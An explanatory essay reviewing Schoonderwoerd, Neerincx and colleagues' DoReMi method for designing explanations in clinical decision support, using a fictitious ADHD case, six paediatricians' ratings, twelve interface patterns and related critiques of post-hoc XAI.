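# Mark Neerincx and colleagues on human-centered design patterns for explainable clinical decision support

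## The argument for starting from clinicians' needs

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that gives a clinician advice about a patient, such as a suggested diagnosis. Many now use machine learning models, which find statistical patterns in past patients' records and use them to estimate how likely each diagnosis is for a new patient. Suppose a paediatrician sees a seven-year-old who never finishes her schoolwork. The paediatrician enters the answers from behaviour questionnaires completed by the girl's mother and teacher, and the software displays "ADHD" (attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder) with no reasons. This result matches the judgment of a paediatrician who already suspected ADHD, but one who saw nothing abnormal can't tell from the output alone whether the software detected a real problem or made a mistake.

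Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The paediatrician here lacks a post-hoc local explanation, which explains one particular output after the model has given it. It might list the questionnaire answers that pushed the model towards ADHD. Such explanations are meant to produce calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. A clinician with too little trust ignores good advice, while too much trust leads to over-reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is wrong or without checking it.

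In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) worked through a design case with Dutch paediatricians. They argue that designers should establish what clinicians need to know before considering what an explanation algorithm can output.

### Why a list of features is not enough

XAI researchers have put much of their effort into extracting information from models. A typical method reports how much each feature, meaning each piece of input such as a questionnaire score, contributed to an output. One of the most popular in medicine is SHAP. It takes the gap between the model's average output and its output for one patient, and divides that gap among the features, as Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, describe. In symbols:

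output for this patient = average output + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. Suppose the model's average output is a 10% chance of ADHD and its output for this girl is 70%. SHAP divides the 60-point difference among the features. It might assign 40 points to the teacher's attention score, 25 to the mother's, and −5 to a low hyperactivity score. LIME, another common method, produces a similar list by making small changes to the patient's data, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simple model to the results.

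Schoonderwoerd and colleagues call such methods valuable and rely on them for some of their own interface designs. But they object to stopping at a list of the inputs that mattered to the model, because that list may not help the paediatrician who has to decide what to do about the girl. Prince, Mirsky and colleagues (2025) make the same point about brain tumour care in *Current state and promise of user-centered design to harness explainable AI*, saying that LIME and SHAP mainly suit AI engineers and researchers and that clinicians may find them hard to interpret.

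The argument next draws on the social-science view that an explanation is always a response to a request, spoken or not, by a particular person in a particular context. A developer looking for a bug needs a different explanation than a doctor does, and a doctor needs different material to explain a diagnosis to a colleague than to a parent. Agreement may matter too, since a clinician who disagrees with the system may mostly want help finding the source of the disagreement. Experience may also matter, since someone who has used the software for a year has already partly learned how it behaves.

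Designers therefore cannot sensibly choose a technique until they know who is asking, what they are asking and why. SHAP is a reasonable way to show which inputs drove an output, but a paediatrician could easily care more about how often the software is wrong about children like their patient, which SHAP does not show.

There is some evidence of this mismatch. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Bienefeld and colleagues with 112 clinicians and developers. It concerned a system that predicts a complication of brain haemorrhage. The developers cared about whether they could interpret the model, while the clinicians wanted to know whether its output was clinically plausible. The survey also covers a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023), in which practitioners found SHAP explanations of diabetes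 risk informative but too complex. They preferred simple bar charts with data from comparable patients.

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues also rely on a shakier premise, that clinicians have been slow to accept CDSSs mainly because the systems could not give meaningful explanations. The works they cite for this date from 2000 to 2007. Gambetti and colleagues point to other causes, including that developers rarely evaluated their systems with clinicians and paid too little attention to how clinicians work. Better explanations would not fix problems such as a tool interrupting a consultation at the wrong moment.

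The argument gives designers a good reason to ask clinicians first, but it does not establish that clinicians can say in advance what will help them, or that giving them what they ask for leads to better decisions. The authors' research question sets a higher standard, because they want explanations that make the joint performance of human and AI "effective, efficient and satisfactory".

### The three parts of DoReMi

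Schoonderwoerd and colleagues propose a method called DoReMi, after its three parts: domain analysis, requirements elicitation and multi-modal interaction design. Each part produces something that another part uses, and designers can revise the requirements based on what they learn from testing.

In domain analysis, designers establish who will use the system, for which tasks and with what expected benefit, and whether explanations would be useful at all. They can interview experts, watch them work or read the literature. This gives them a description of the context of use and a first concept of the explanation. In the paediatric case, this concept was a list of 20 information elements, the kinds of information that an explanation of a diagnosis could contain, such as how certain the diagnosis is.

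It is easy to skip asking whether a tool is worth explaining. Prince and colleagues observe that people already distinguish tumour from healthy brain tissue very well, so an AI tool for that task has little room to improve on them, however good its explanations.

The authors began their own domain analysis in an odd way for a method that puts the user first. They drew the 20 elements from published work and checked the categories with colleagues who were XAI experts. Their account of this step mentions no clinicians, although they write elsewhere that clinicians took part in all three components. The paediatricians later rated the list and could add to it.

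Requirements elicitation is meant to establish what users need from an explanation and whether it should change with the situation. Suitable methods include questionnaires, group discussions and think-aloud sessions, in which people voice their thoughts as they work. The authors insist that users get a case with enough detail to react to, because people find it hard to state needs in the abstract. They also recommend having users explain the case themselves, since the reasons people give hint at the reasons they expect to receive. This part produces use cases and a set of requirements. The authors ran their first study here, a questionnaire for six paediatricians.

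In multi-modal interaction design, designers work out how to present the required information in text and images so that people understand it. They wait until this point to look for an XAI method that can supply the information. They then build mock-up screens, test them with users, and add what they have learned to a library of design patterns. The element about certainty went through the whole process. It came from the literature, the paediatricians rated its importance, and it became a five-point scale in ordinary words.

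Little of this sequence is new. Understanding, defining, designing and evaluating are the usual phases of human-centered design, and Neerincx and colleagues cite others who had already applied them to intelligent systems. Among them are Eiband and colleagues (2018), who described a staged process for making existing systems more transparent, and Wolf (2019), who described scenarios of use that help designers find out early where users will want explanations.

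Neerincx and colleagues claim to add reusable knowledge in the form of design patterns. A design pattern describes a recurring design problem, with an example solution and the reasons for it. They take the idea from Christopher Alexander's 1977 book on towns and buildings. In DoReMi, every problem has the form "the user needs to know X", and the stated reasons tie the requirement to the design. A team building a different system for different clinicians with the same need could then reuse the solution and judge from the reasons whether it still fits.

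The claim is somewhat too strong. Neerincx and colleagues call their solutions "more or less" generic, and they had tried them on only one fictitious child. They give written reasons for only four of the twelve patterns, the ones whose design choices they considered non-trivial, so designers will have to guess the reasons for the other eight.

### Neerincx's part in the work

Mark Neerincx was the paper's corresponding author. Its credit statement lists both him and Karel van den Bosch for validation and for reviewing and editing the text. Schoonderwoerd led the work and is credited with the concept, method, investigation and original draft. Jorritsma shares the credit for the draft and drew the initial versions of the patterns. According to TNO's *Mark Neerincx*, Neerincx is a principal scientist at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, and professor of human-centered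 computing at Delft University of Technology.

His influence is easier to see in the earlier work the paper builds on. Its procedure for producing patterns comes from a 2016 paper on which he was first author. The procedure is to identify the key design problems, search for existing patterns, and draft and test a new one where none exists. He also co-authored the 2019 paper from which the group took its account of calibrated trust.

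### Whether designers now ask first

In a 2025 survey, Gambetti and colleagues examined 31 studies, published after 2017, in which people evaluated explanations in a CDSS. More than 80% of the systems used post-hoc methods. They report that researchers gathered clinicians' feedback before developing the system in only 12 of the 31 studies, though they list 11. The share across the whole field is probably lower, since the survey excludes systems that nobody tested with users.

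Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched more broadly for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and included 82 user studies, 50 of them on decision support. They see a growing focus on human-centred approaches. Yet 58 of the 82 studies presented feature importance as an explanation, and 36 of those presented no other kind. Popular algorithms produce feature importance more readily than other explanations. It is unclear from these counts how many of the 58 teams chose it because their users had asked for it, but 58 is a lot if needs vary with the person and the context.

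They also report that for 102 of the 116 participant groups in the 82 studies, the researchers did not specify what the participants knew about machine learning. This is a basic omission if a good explanation depends on who is asking.

The evaluations also tend to be small. Gambetti and colleagues report a median of about 16 participants, and only nine studies had at least 30. In the other survey, 21 of the quantitative studies (51%) had 16 participants or fewer. Clinicians' attitudes to the explanations were positive in 20 of the 31 studies that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed, neutral in 11 and negative in none. It is encouraging that clinicians tend to like explanations, but they can like an explanation that misleads them. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues still describe the practical value of XAI methods as "insufficiently validated in real-world settings".

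So researchers now test explanations with clinicians more often than they used to, but asking clinicians before building anything remains the less common practice.

One difficulty for needs-first design is that clinicians can ask for information that no existing method can reliably supply. In the larger survey, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded studies that had no AI component or in which a person played the part of the AI, on the grounds that real models and explanation methods have limits that the design of an explanation has to take into account. The paediatric case study used a fictitious CDSS, so it would have been excluded too. DoReMi does tell designers to check which methods are suitable, but nobody in this case study had to make one work.

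### The objection that validation matters more

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam raised a more basic objection in "The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care", also from 2021. They accept that explanations can help people examine how a model behaves in general, but they reject relying on explanations of its output for an individual patient, the kind Schoonderwoerd and colleagues set out to design. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument in "Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare", users often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible for a particular case, so they rely on unsupported intuition.

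For example, a heat map on a medical image may highlight the area around a kidney. The radiologist will naturally assume that the model recognised the kidney, but it may have responded to something irrelevant in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that clinicians should trust rigorous validation rather than such explanations, meaning tests on many different populations which show that patients do better when the system is used. Other critics add that medicine already relies on drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that they work.

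This stems from doubt about whether post-hoc explanations are true. They approximate the model from its inputs and outputs and do not reproduce its computation. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend such explanations, quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that they must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. They also cite a finding that explanation methods can produce reassuring results even for untrained models.

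Careful interface design does not remove this doubt and could make the problem worse. A clear, attractive screen makes an explanation easier to believe, whether or not it matches what the model did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns that a persuasive explanation may increase clinicians' trust without making them better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

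Cinà and colleagues reply that the choice between validation and explanation is a "false dichotomy". They argue that every system should be thoroughly evaluated by default, and that whether a tool also needs explanations is a separate question. Software that speeds up image reconstruction in the background may need none, while a tool that predicts complications may need them so that clinicians can weigh the reasons for its predictions. They add that the problem with heat maps arises mostly with images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. A glucose level or body mass index has a meaning of its own, so a clinician can judge whether it is a plausible reason for the output.

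The paediatric case is of this second type, since its inputs are largely questionnaire scores. Even so, the reply only partly succeeds. A paediatrician can judge whether a high attention-problem score is a good reason to suspect ADHD, but cannot check whether the model's output was based on that score.

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues could reply that they never offered explanation as a substitute for testing. The system's performance on similar cases is one of their 20 information elements and has its own design pattern, so clinicians would see validation results as part of the explanation. They also write that users' ratings can only estimate how explanations affect understanding, trust and reliance, and they want to determine those effects by measuring how people behave with a working prototype. They are closer to Ghassemi's group on the need for evidence than the titles of their papers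 suggest.

Neerincx and colleagues have a harder time answering the doubt about whether explanations are true. They adopt a definition that requires an explanation to be comprehensible and to approximate the system's model accurately. Their case study used a fictitious system with no model to approximate, so it could only address comprehensibility.

Hatherley and colleagues would say that this matters less than it seems. Human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and their colleagues still find those reasons useful. An approximate explanation can still be useful if it helps clinicians predict what the system will do and catch its errors. On that view, explanations should be judged by whether clinicians make better decisions with them than without them, and experiments so far have had mixed results.

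## What six paediatricians wanted explanations to contain

To choose what explanations should contain, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues first read about how clinicians make diagnoses. Clinicians cross-check information about a patient to avoid missing a disorder or diagnosing one in a healthy child. The researchers reasoned that an explanation could help clinicians stay careful by including evidence for and against a diagnosis, other possible diagnoses and comparisons with similar patients.

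### The 20 information elements

The authors drew up their list of 20 information elements from this reading and sorted them into eight categories. Some categories come from social-science research on how people explain things to each other. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing this diagnosis over a named alternative. A counterfactual explanation describes how the diagnosis would differ if an input had been different. The table illustrates each category for a child with suspected ADHD.

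| Category | Information elements | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| General | The patient information behind the diagnosis; why it points to this diagnosis; a description of the condition; its prevalence | What ADHD is and how common it is |
| Evidence | Information that supports the diagnosis; information that contradicts it | High scores for attention problems, but low scores for hyperactivity |
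| Contrastive | Other conceivable diagnoses; why this diagnosis and not another | Why ADHD and not autism |
| Counterfactual | The likely diagnosis if a feature had been different; the value at which the diagnosis would change | With a lower attention-problem score, the output would be "no abnormality" |
| Case-based | Similar cases with the same diagnosis; how this case relates to a similar one; a typical case; how this case relates to the typical one; different cases with the same diagnosis | Another seven-year-old with similar scores and the same diagnosis |
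| Certainty | How certain the diagnosis is; what information would make it more certain | Scores for impulsivity are missing and would help |
| Input data | How anyone established that a feature was present; what information matters for this type of diagnosis | The teacher's answers show that the child is easily distracted |
| System performance | How the system performs on similar cases | How often it is right about children like this one |

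### Miriam and the seven situations

An experienced paediatrician helped the researchers write a test case about Miriam, a fictitious seven-year-old with signs of ADHD. Her file held a short report of a conversation with her and her mother, plus three questionnaires. Her mother had filled in the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, which has 25 items on emotional and behavioural problems. Her mother and her teacher had each filled in an 18-item questionnaire on ADHD symptoms. The file suggested ADHD but left some room for disagreement. Paediatricians in this setting judge which diagnosis is likely and can then refer the child to a specialist, but they don't make the definitive diagnosis.

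Six paediatricians from different health centres in one region of the Netherlands took part in this first study. They had 18.6 years of clinical experience on average, knew a little about AI and were not at all familiar with clinical decision support systems. They spent about 50 minutes on a questionnaire in the same conference room, without talking to each other.

The paediatricians first diagnosed Miriam, and all six chose ADHD. They then rated how important each information element would be for explaining that diagnosis in five situations. In three, the listener was a colleague who was impartial, agreed, or saw no abnormality. In the other two, it was Miriam's mother, who agreed or disagreed. They rated 18 of the 20 elements from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("very important"). The researchers left out the other two because they considered them specific to a system.

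Next, the paediatricians read about a fictitious CDSS that had learned from a large amount of patient data and worked well in many cases but not all. It suggested ADHD in one situation and no abnormality in the other, both times without an explanation. For each situation, the paediatricians rated all 20 elements, now worded as questions they might want to ask the system, such as how certain it was. Anyone who answered everything gave 130 ratings. The session ended with a short group interview.

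### What they rated highly

Most of the median ratings were high. With six paediatricians, a median above 3 means that at least half of them rated the element "important" or "very important". The share of medians above 3 was 78% when the paediatricians were explaining to others and 80% when the system was explaining to them.

Seven elements did best in explanations from the system. All the paediatricians rated them 4 or 5, and most gave them a 5, whichever diagnosis the system suggested:

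- the patient information that the system used
- the information that supports the diagnosis
- the information that contradicts it
- other conceivable diagnoses
- how certain the system is
- what information would make the diagnosis more certain
- how the system performs on similar cases

This is decent evidence against starting from the algorithm, because a SHAP list would cover only the first three of the seven items.

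Five elements had a median of 3 or lower in at least one of the two system situations: the description of the condition, its prevalence, the typical case, the account of how a feature was established, and the likely diagnosis if a feature had been different. Unsurprisingly, doctors with this much experience don't need software to describe ADHD. Still, these elements got a 5 from at least one paediatrician.

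The paediatricians also differed a lot from each other. One gave the two counterfactual elements a median of 4 across the situations, while another gave them a 2. Nobody rated everything high or everything low, so Neerincx and colleagues conclude that clinicians have personal preferences and that designers should personalise explanations. Some of the spread may also have arisen because the paediatricians, working from one-line descriptions, confused counterfactual with contrastive explanations. Neerincx and colleagues mix up the two themselves when they illustrate a counterfactual explanation with the statement that Miriam has ADHD and not autism because she is social but easily distracted, which is contrastive by their own categories.

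What the paediatricians wanted to explain depended less on the listener than the authors had allowed for, though the differences make sense. The paediatricians thought a description of ADHD and its prevalence mattered more for a parent than for a colleague, and comparisons with similar patients mattered less. They considered alternative diagnoses most important when talking to colleagues. They all rated certainty highly for a mother who disagreed with them, and they all wanted to tell anyone who saw no abnormality why the information pointed to ADHD. Two added in a free-text box that they would tell a disagreeing colleague what could happen if Miriam went undiagnosed.

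### Evidence against the diagnosis

All the paediatricians wanted the system to give them evidence against its diagnosis, but not all thought it important to mention such evidence when explaining their own diagnoses to others. The same was true of information that would make the diagnosis more certain. The authors take this as a sign that clinicians want to use the system to be more critical. In the group interview, the paediatricians said they valued being able to compare the evidence for and against several diagnoses, which supports this interpretation.

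This is probably the study's most useful result for designers. An explanation with only supporting evidence does little to help a clinician spot a wrong diagnosis, and clinicians who leave the evidence against a diagnosis out of their own explanations still want to see it.

The result may have nothing to do with AI. The paediatricians rated what they would tell other people and what they wanted to learn from software, but not what they wanted to learn from a colleague. They might want counter-evidence from anyone whose judgement they have to check. The design advice would be the same, but the ratings can't show that clinicians hold software and colleagues to different standards.

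### Whether agreement with the system matters

The paediatricians rated the same seven elements highest whether the system agreed with their suggestion of ADHD or suggested no abnormality. This gives little support to the idea, raised in the paper's introduction, that clinicians might need different information when they disagree with the system.

This result is weaker than it looks. The seven elements already had a median of 5 when the system agreed, so their medians could not rise when it disagreed. The paediatricians had also gone through much the same list five times before they reached the system, so they could easily repeat earlier answers.

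Other research suggests that disagreement does matter. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, reviewed 22 studies of what health professionals want from medical AI. In one of these, a Greek survey by Panagoulias and colleagues (2023), medical staff and students rated certainty and reasoning as very important, particularly when the AI's recommendation conflicted with their own diagnosis. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview research, likewise concludes that people find explanations crucial above all when the AI's results differ from clinicians' judgement.

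For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia, five of whom worked with children or newborns. The researchers suggest that senior clinicians may use AI mainly to confirm what they already think, and look at the explanation mostly when the output is unexpected. Half of the 14 asked for explanations that were short, simple and optional.

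These findings are compatible with the paediatricians' ratings, which measured how important it was to be *able* to ask the system each question. A clinician may want an answer to be available every time but read it only when surprised. If so, a designer should keep the content the same in both cases and let the clinician decide when to open it.

### What they expected to need later

Neerincx and colleagues also asked the paediatricians whether they would still want the same information after working with the system for some time and learning that most of its advice was correct. All six said no, because they would by then be familiar with how the system reached its decisions. They expected to still want the evidence for and against a diagnosis and the system's certainty, but to care less about which information the system had used and about the diagnoses in similar cases.

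This is a forecast by people who had no experience with such systems, and the question included a reason for them to need less explanation. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most at the start and less as users gain confidence in the predictions. But none of their 14 participants had used an AI-driven tool for clinical decisions either, so their conclusion is also mostly a forecast. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues suggest following users over a longer period, which would be a much better way to find out whether they come to need less explanation.

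### What the ratings can support

Neerincx and colleagues call the study exploratory and did no inferential statistics, which is reasonable with six participants. One participant skipped six items and another skipped four, which they say left ten elements with "four ratings instead of five". This appears to be a small slip for five instead of six, since they refer to six clinicians everywhere else. One missing rating would rarely change a median by much.

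The bigger problem is that the paediatricians rated almost everything as important. They were rating a list of sensible items, and three of the five labels on the scale were degrees of importance, so even the midpoint meant "somewhat important". Neerincx and colleagues admit that high ratings are unsurprising for a list built from information clinicians often use.

The six paediatricians also answered questions about only one case, that of a fictitious girl. They may have considered a description of the condition and its prevalence unnecessary because every paediatrician knows ADHD well, and they might have wanted both for a rare disorder. Liu and colleagues nevertheless cite the ratings as confirmation of themes from their review and write, on the evidence of these six people's answers, that clinicians found these elements very important in "any scenario" involving such a system.

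Schoonderwoerd and colleagues also treat the list as exhaustive because the participants added almost nothing to it, but people who have just rated 20 items may not have the energy to suggest more. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) held open-ended interviews of about half an hour with 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from fields including general practice, surgery and oncology. In about half of the interviews, the clinicians brought up the model's background, such as which data its developers had trained it on, how large the sample was and how they had validated it. The 20 elements include the system's performance on similar cases but nothing about the training data, such as whether it came mostly from boys, which a paediatrician might reasonably want to know.

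On other points the Dutch interviews match the ratings. The clinicians wanted to know how certain a prediction was. They were less enthusiastic about counterfactual explanations, and one objected that these shift attention from the current patient to a different one. Of the three types of explanation Röber and colleagues showed them, they tended to prefer feature importance scores, which they could understand quickly. Some admitted that they may have preferred these scores because they already knew them, and some doubted that a complex decision could be so simple. Röber and colleagues also cite interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019) with 10 clinicians, who found comparisons with similar patients less helpful because patients who look alike can have very different outcomes.

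Researchers who ask open questions also tend to hear less enthusiasm for explanations. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study about patients with several long-term conditions, 9 of 20 participants said they would have more confidence in a recommendation if they knew the rationale. Most of the clinicians in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, which concerns software that reads electrocardiograms, didn't particularly mind how an algorithm reached its decision as long as it was highly accurate. One said, "I actually want to know less", because clinicians already have too much to take in. Someone who doesn't mention explanations in an interview may still want them, and reading an electrocardiogram in an emergency is very different from assessing a child's behaviour. But Schoonderwoerd and colleagues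 conclude that clinicians "really need explanations" without having asked the paediatricians whether they would accept a well-tested system that gave none.

Six participants is not unusually few for this kind of work. In *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support*, Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2025) found 11 studies in which researchers involved health professionals in developing an explainable system for hospitals. Only four of the teams consulted users before designing anything. Two of them consulted two people each at that stage, and the others consulted seven and 21.

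Van Dort and colleagues also criticise all 11 studies for not examining how the researchers may have influenced the results. The same criticism applies to the paediatric study, where Schoonderwoerd introduced the session, answered questions during it and helped analyse the written answers. The authors don't discuss what effect this may have had, but it may have made the paediatricians more polite about the idea in the group interview, where all six were very positive. Van Dort and colleagues add that junior and senior doctors use decision support differently, and the paediatric study recruited only experienced clinicians.

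The main problem is that nobody had to choose, and more participants would not have fixed it. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 American nurses and physicians explanations from a working model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. When asked whether they would rather see every feature or only the most important few, 30 chose the few. Only 18 wanted to see several types of explanation together. The physicians also rated explanations as more important after seeing some than before, while the nurses' ratings did not change. This is a reason to be cautious about what clinicians say they want before they have used any explanations.

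Schoonderwoerd and colleagues list prioritising requirements among the techniques for this part of DoReMi, so they could have asked each paediatrician to pick the five most important elements. The ratings gave them little basis for leaving anything out, and they designed interfaces for all 20 elements, even though they warn that too much detail can lead to over-reliance.

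## The twelve design patterns and how the paediatricians rated them

A designer may know that paediatricians want to see how certain a system is, but still has to choose whether to show this as a percentage, a coloured bar or a sentence. The design patterns are meant to help with such choices.

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues designed the certainty pattern for users who need to know how certain the system is of its diagnosis. The example solution is a screen about Miriam, accompanied by a written explanation of why the screen uses words. Each pattern solves one small problem, so designers can use only the ones they need.

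### From needs to screens

The team went through six steps for each pattern:

1. State the design problem, using the results of the first study.
2. Decide which information elements the solution needs.
3. Search the XAI literature and ask AI experts for a technique that can get this information from the system.
4. Ask design experts how to present it clearly.
5. Draw a concept interface.
6. Refine it in discussions with AI and interaction design experts.

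The team used input from clinicians, who saw the screens only once they were finished, in the first step alone. The team aimed to cover all 20 information elements and combined those they thought belonged together.

| Pattern | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|
| 1. Class information | What the condition is and how common it is |
| 2. Available and relevant information | What information the system used, and what matters for this type of diagnosis |
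| 3. Certainty | How certain the system is |
| 4. Supporting and contradicting information | What speaks for and against the diagnosis |
| 5. Feature value origin | How anyone established that a feature was present |
| 6. Alternative classifications | Which other diagnoses are conceivable |
| 7. Contrastive explanation and thresholds | Why this diagnosis and not another, and at what value it would change |
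| 8. Counterfactuals about the diagnosis | The likely diagnosis if a feature had been different |
| 9. Counterfactuals about certainty | What information would make the diagnosis more certain |
| 10. Comparison to other cases | How similar cases turned out, and how this case relates to them |
| 11. Comparison to typical cases | What a typical case looks like, and how this case relates to it |
| 12. Performance on similar cases | How well the system does on cases like this one |

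Neerincx and colleagues list these patterns as covering only 19 of the 20 elements. The missing element is the reason the patient information points to this diagnosis, which all six paediatricians had wanted to give to anyone who saw no abnormality. No XAI method could easily supply it. SHAP can show that a high attention-problem score raised the model's output, but explaining why such a score is a sign of ADHD takes medical knowledge that paediatricians already have and Miriam's mother may not.

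### Evidence for and against ADHD

The screen for pattern 4 is a bar chart. Two bars at the top show the total evidence for and against the diagnosis, and the bars below show what each feature contributed. In the earlier SHAP example, with its invented contributions of 40, 25 and −5 points, the top bars would show 65 points for ADHD and 5 against. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues draw all the bars in the same direction so that their sizes are easier to compare, and use colour to distinguish evidence for the diagnosis from evidence against it. Some designers draw the two in opposite directions instead.

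In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) quote a designer whose clinicians wanted to know what evidence supported or contradicted an AI system's decisions. The designer showed them feature contributions, but they preferred evidence from the medical literature. The problem statement of pattern 4 covers both kinds of evidence, so a designer could correctly choose that pattern and still build a screen that shows the kind clinicians don't want.

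### Why ADHD and not autism

With pattern 7, the paediatrician selects an alternative diagnosis and sees the rules that distinguish it from the system's suggestion. For Miriam, the screen might show that an autism diagnosis would require a prosocial score of 4 or lower, with her own score of 8 in parentheses (both numbers are invented). The paediatrician can see how far Miriam's score is from the threshold.

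Miller (2017) writes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most scholars of explanation think every why-question implies a contrast, even if nobody names the alternative. "Why ADHD?" could mean "why not autism?" or "why not a healthy, restless child?", and these questions have different answers.

The design comes from van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, a paper that Neerincx co-authored. They call the model's output the fact and the alternative the foil. Their method uses a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions until each case reaches an endpoint, or leaf. To explain why the output is ADHD and not autism, the method does the following:

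1. It takes ADHD as the fact and autism as the foil.
2. It samples or generates a set of patient records and runs the model on each one.
3. It trains a decision tree to separate the records that the model classifies as autism from all the others. Records that resemble Miriam's count for more.
4. It finds the leaf that Miriam's record reaches, and then the nearest leaf for autism, meaning the one with the fewest questions in between.
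5. It drops the conditions that the two leaves share, merges any that concern the same feature, and presents the rest.

Suppose both leaves require a total problem score above 15, but only the autism leaf requires a prosocial score of 4 or lower. The explanation is then just the prosocial rule, because both leaves share the other condition. The reverse question, "Why autism and not ADHD?", would need a different tree, trained to recognise ADHD.

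Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method with four types of model on public data about iris flowers, diabetes and heart disease. The explanations were short, with 1.33 conditions on average. The trees matched the models' outputs with a mean F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. In some of the diabetes cases, the method found no difference between fact and foil, so it gave no explanation. The researchers had not yet tested the explanations with users but planned to.

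The threshold on the screen comes from the tree and only approximates the model's behaviour. A paediatrician may read that autism requires a score of 4 or lower, even though the model's output would already change at 5. Showing Miriam's exact score next to the threshold makes the rule look more precise than it is.

### Children like Miriam

Pattern 10 uses parallel coordinates, a common way to plot data with many features. Each feature has its own vertical axis, and a line for each child crosses every axis at that child's value. A thick blue line represents Miriam, and the other lines show similar children and their diagnoses. The screen first shows the four features most important to the system, and the paediatrician can add others or hide some of the diagnoses.

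A grey rectangle on an axis marks the range of values that count as similar, and children outside it disappear from the chart. The system sets the ranges at first, but the paediatrician can change them. If the chart includes children with attention-problem scores from 5 to 10, for example, the paediatrician could narrow this to 7 to 9 and see whether most of the remaining children still have ADHD. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues believed that nobody had used parallel coordinates in AI explanations before. They preferred this chart to an earlier design for breast cancer cases, which they found less intuitive and which didn't let users change the definition of similarity.

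Adjustable similarity is a sensible response to clinicians' doubts about whether the software has picked the right patients for comparison. But it also lets a paediatrician who is already convinced that a child has ADHD adjust the ranges until most of the children left in the comparison group have it. Four of the 12 health professionals whom Sheng and colleagues interviewed warned that a badly chosen comparison group can introduce bias.

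### Certainty in words

The team first designed pattern 3 around a certainty measure that van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues had proposed in *ICM* (2018). The team defined certainty as the probability that the diagnosis is correct, but found this could confuse people when the probability was not high. Users might take 50% for a random guess, or assume any figure below 50% means another diagnosis is more likely.

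That assumption is wrong whenever there are more than two possibilities. Suppose the system gives Miriam these invented probabilities:

- ADHD: 45%
- no abnormality: 30%
- autism: 15%
- anxiety disorder: 10%

ADHD is more likely to be wrong than right, but it is still the best single guess by a wide margin.

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues replaced the percentage with a five-point scale in ordinary words. They compare the scale to a person saying "My best guess is ADHD, but I'm not quite sure". They also switched to a "correlation-based definition" of certainty but did not explain how to calculate it.

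The words avoid the misunderstanding, but nobody can check whether "not quite sure" is accurate unless the designers say which probabilities it stands for. A hospital can check a percentage, because if a system gives 100 children a 45% probability of ADHD, about 45 of them should turn out to have it. Showing the percentages for the other diagnoses as well, as in the list above, would also have prevented the misunderstanding.

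### How often the system is right

The screen for pattern 12 is a confusion matrix, a table that compares the system's outputs with the correct diagnoses. Here is one with invented counts for 200 children similar to Miriam:

| | Has ADHD | Does not have ADHD |
|---|---|---|
| System suggests ADHD | 40 | 15 |
| System does not suggest ADHD | 10 | 135 |

Sensitivity is the share of children with ADHD whom the system identifies. Specificity is the share of children without ADHD for whom the system does not suggest ADHD.

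sensitivity = 40 / (40 + 10) = 80%

specificity = 135 / (135 + 15) = 90%

A paediatrician who sees "ADHD" on the screen wants to know how often the system is right when it suggests ADHD, and neither figure gives this directly. In this example, it is right for 40 of 55 children, or 73%. This share depends heavily on how common ADHD is in the group. If only 10 of the 200 children had it, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly identify 8 of them and wrongly suggest ADHD for 19 others, so only 30% of its ADHD suggestions would be right. A careful reader can work out this share from the counts in the matrix, but few paediatricians will do so during a consultation.

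### The second study

The same six paediatricians came back to evaluate the twelve screens, this time for a box of chocolates. They reread Miriam's case and worked through a printed booklet, with a screen on each left-hand page and six statements on the right. They rated how important each screen was from 1 to 5. On a similar scale, they rated how far they agreed that it

- was understandable
- helped them understand how the system works
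- let them judge when to trust the system and when not to
- improved their decision-making
- showed them how accurate the system is.

The ratings were high again, with 82% of the medians above 3. The median for understandability was at least 4 for every screen, although one paediatrician did not understand the counterfactual screen (pattern 8) and another did not understand the confusion matrix.

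The description of ADHD was rated worst. Its median rating for judging trust was 2 and nobody rated it above 3, which makes sense because a definition of ADHD contains no information about the system. The comparison with other cases and the confusion matrix were rated highest for judging trust, each with a median of 4. All six paediatricians agreed that the bar chart, the list of alternative diagnoses and the comparison with other cases helped them understand how the system works.

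Almost all the paediatricians considered the certainty screen important, but it was among the weakest at showing how the system works and how accurate it is. The verbal scale may be partly responsible, but the researchers can't tell because they showed only one version of each screen. For the same reason, the ratings can't show that any of the twelve solutions is better than an alternative.

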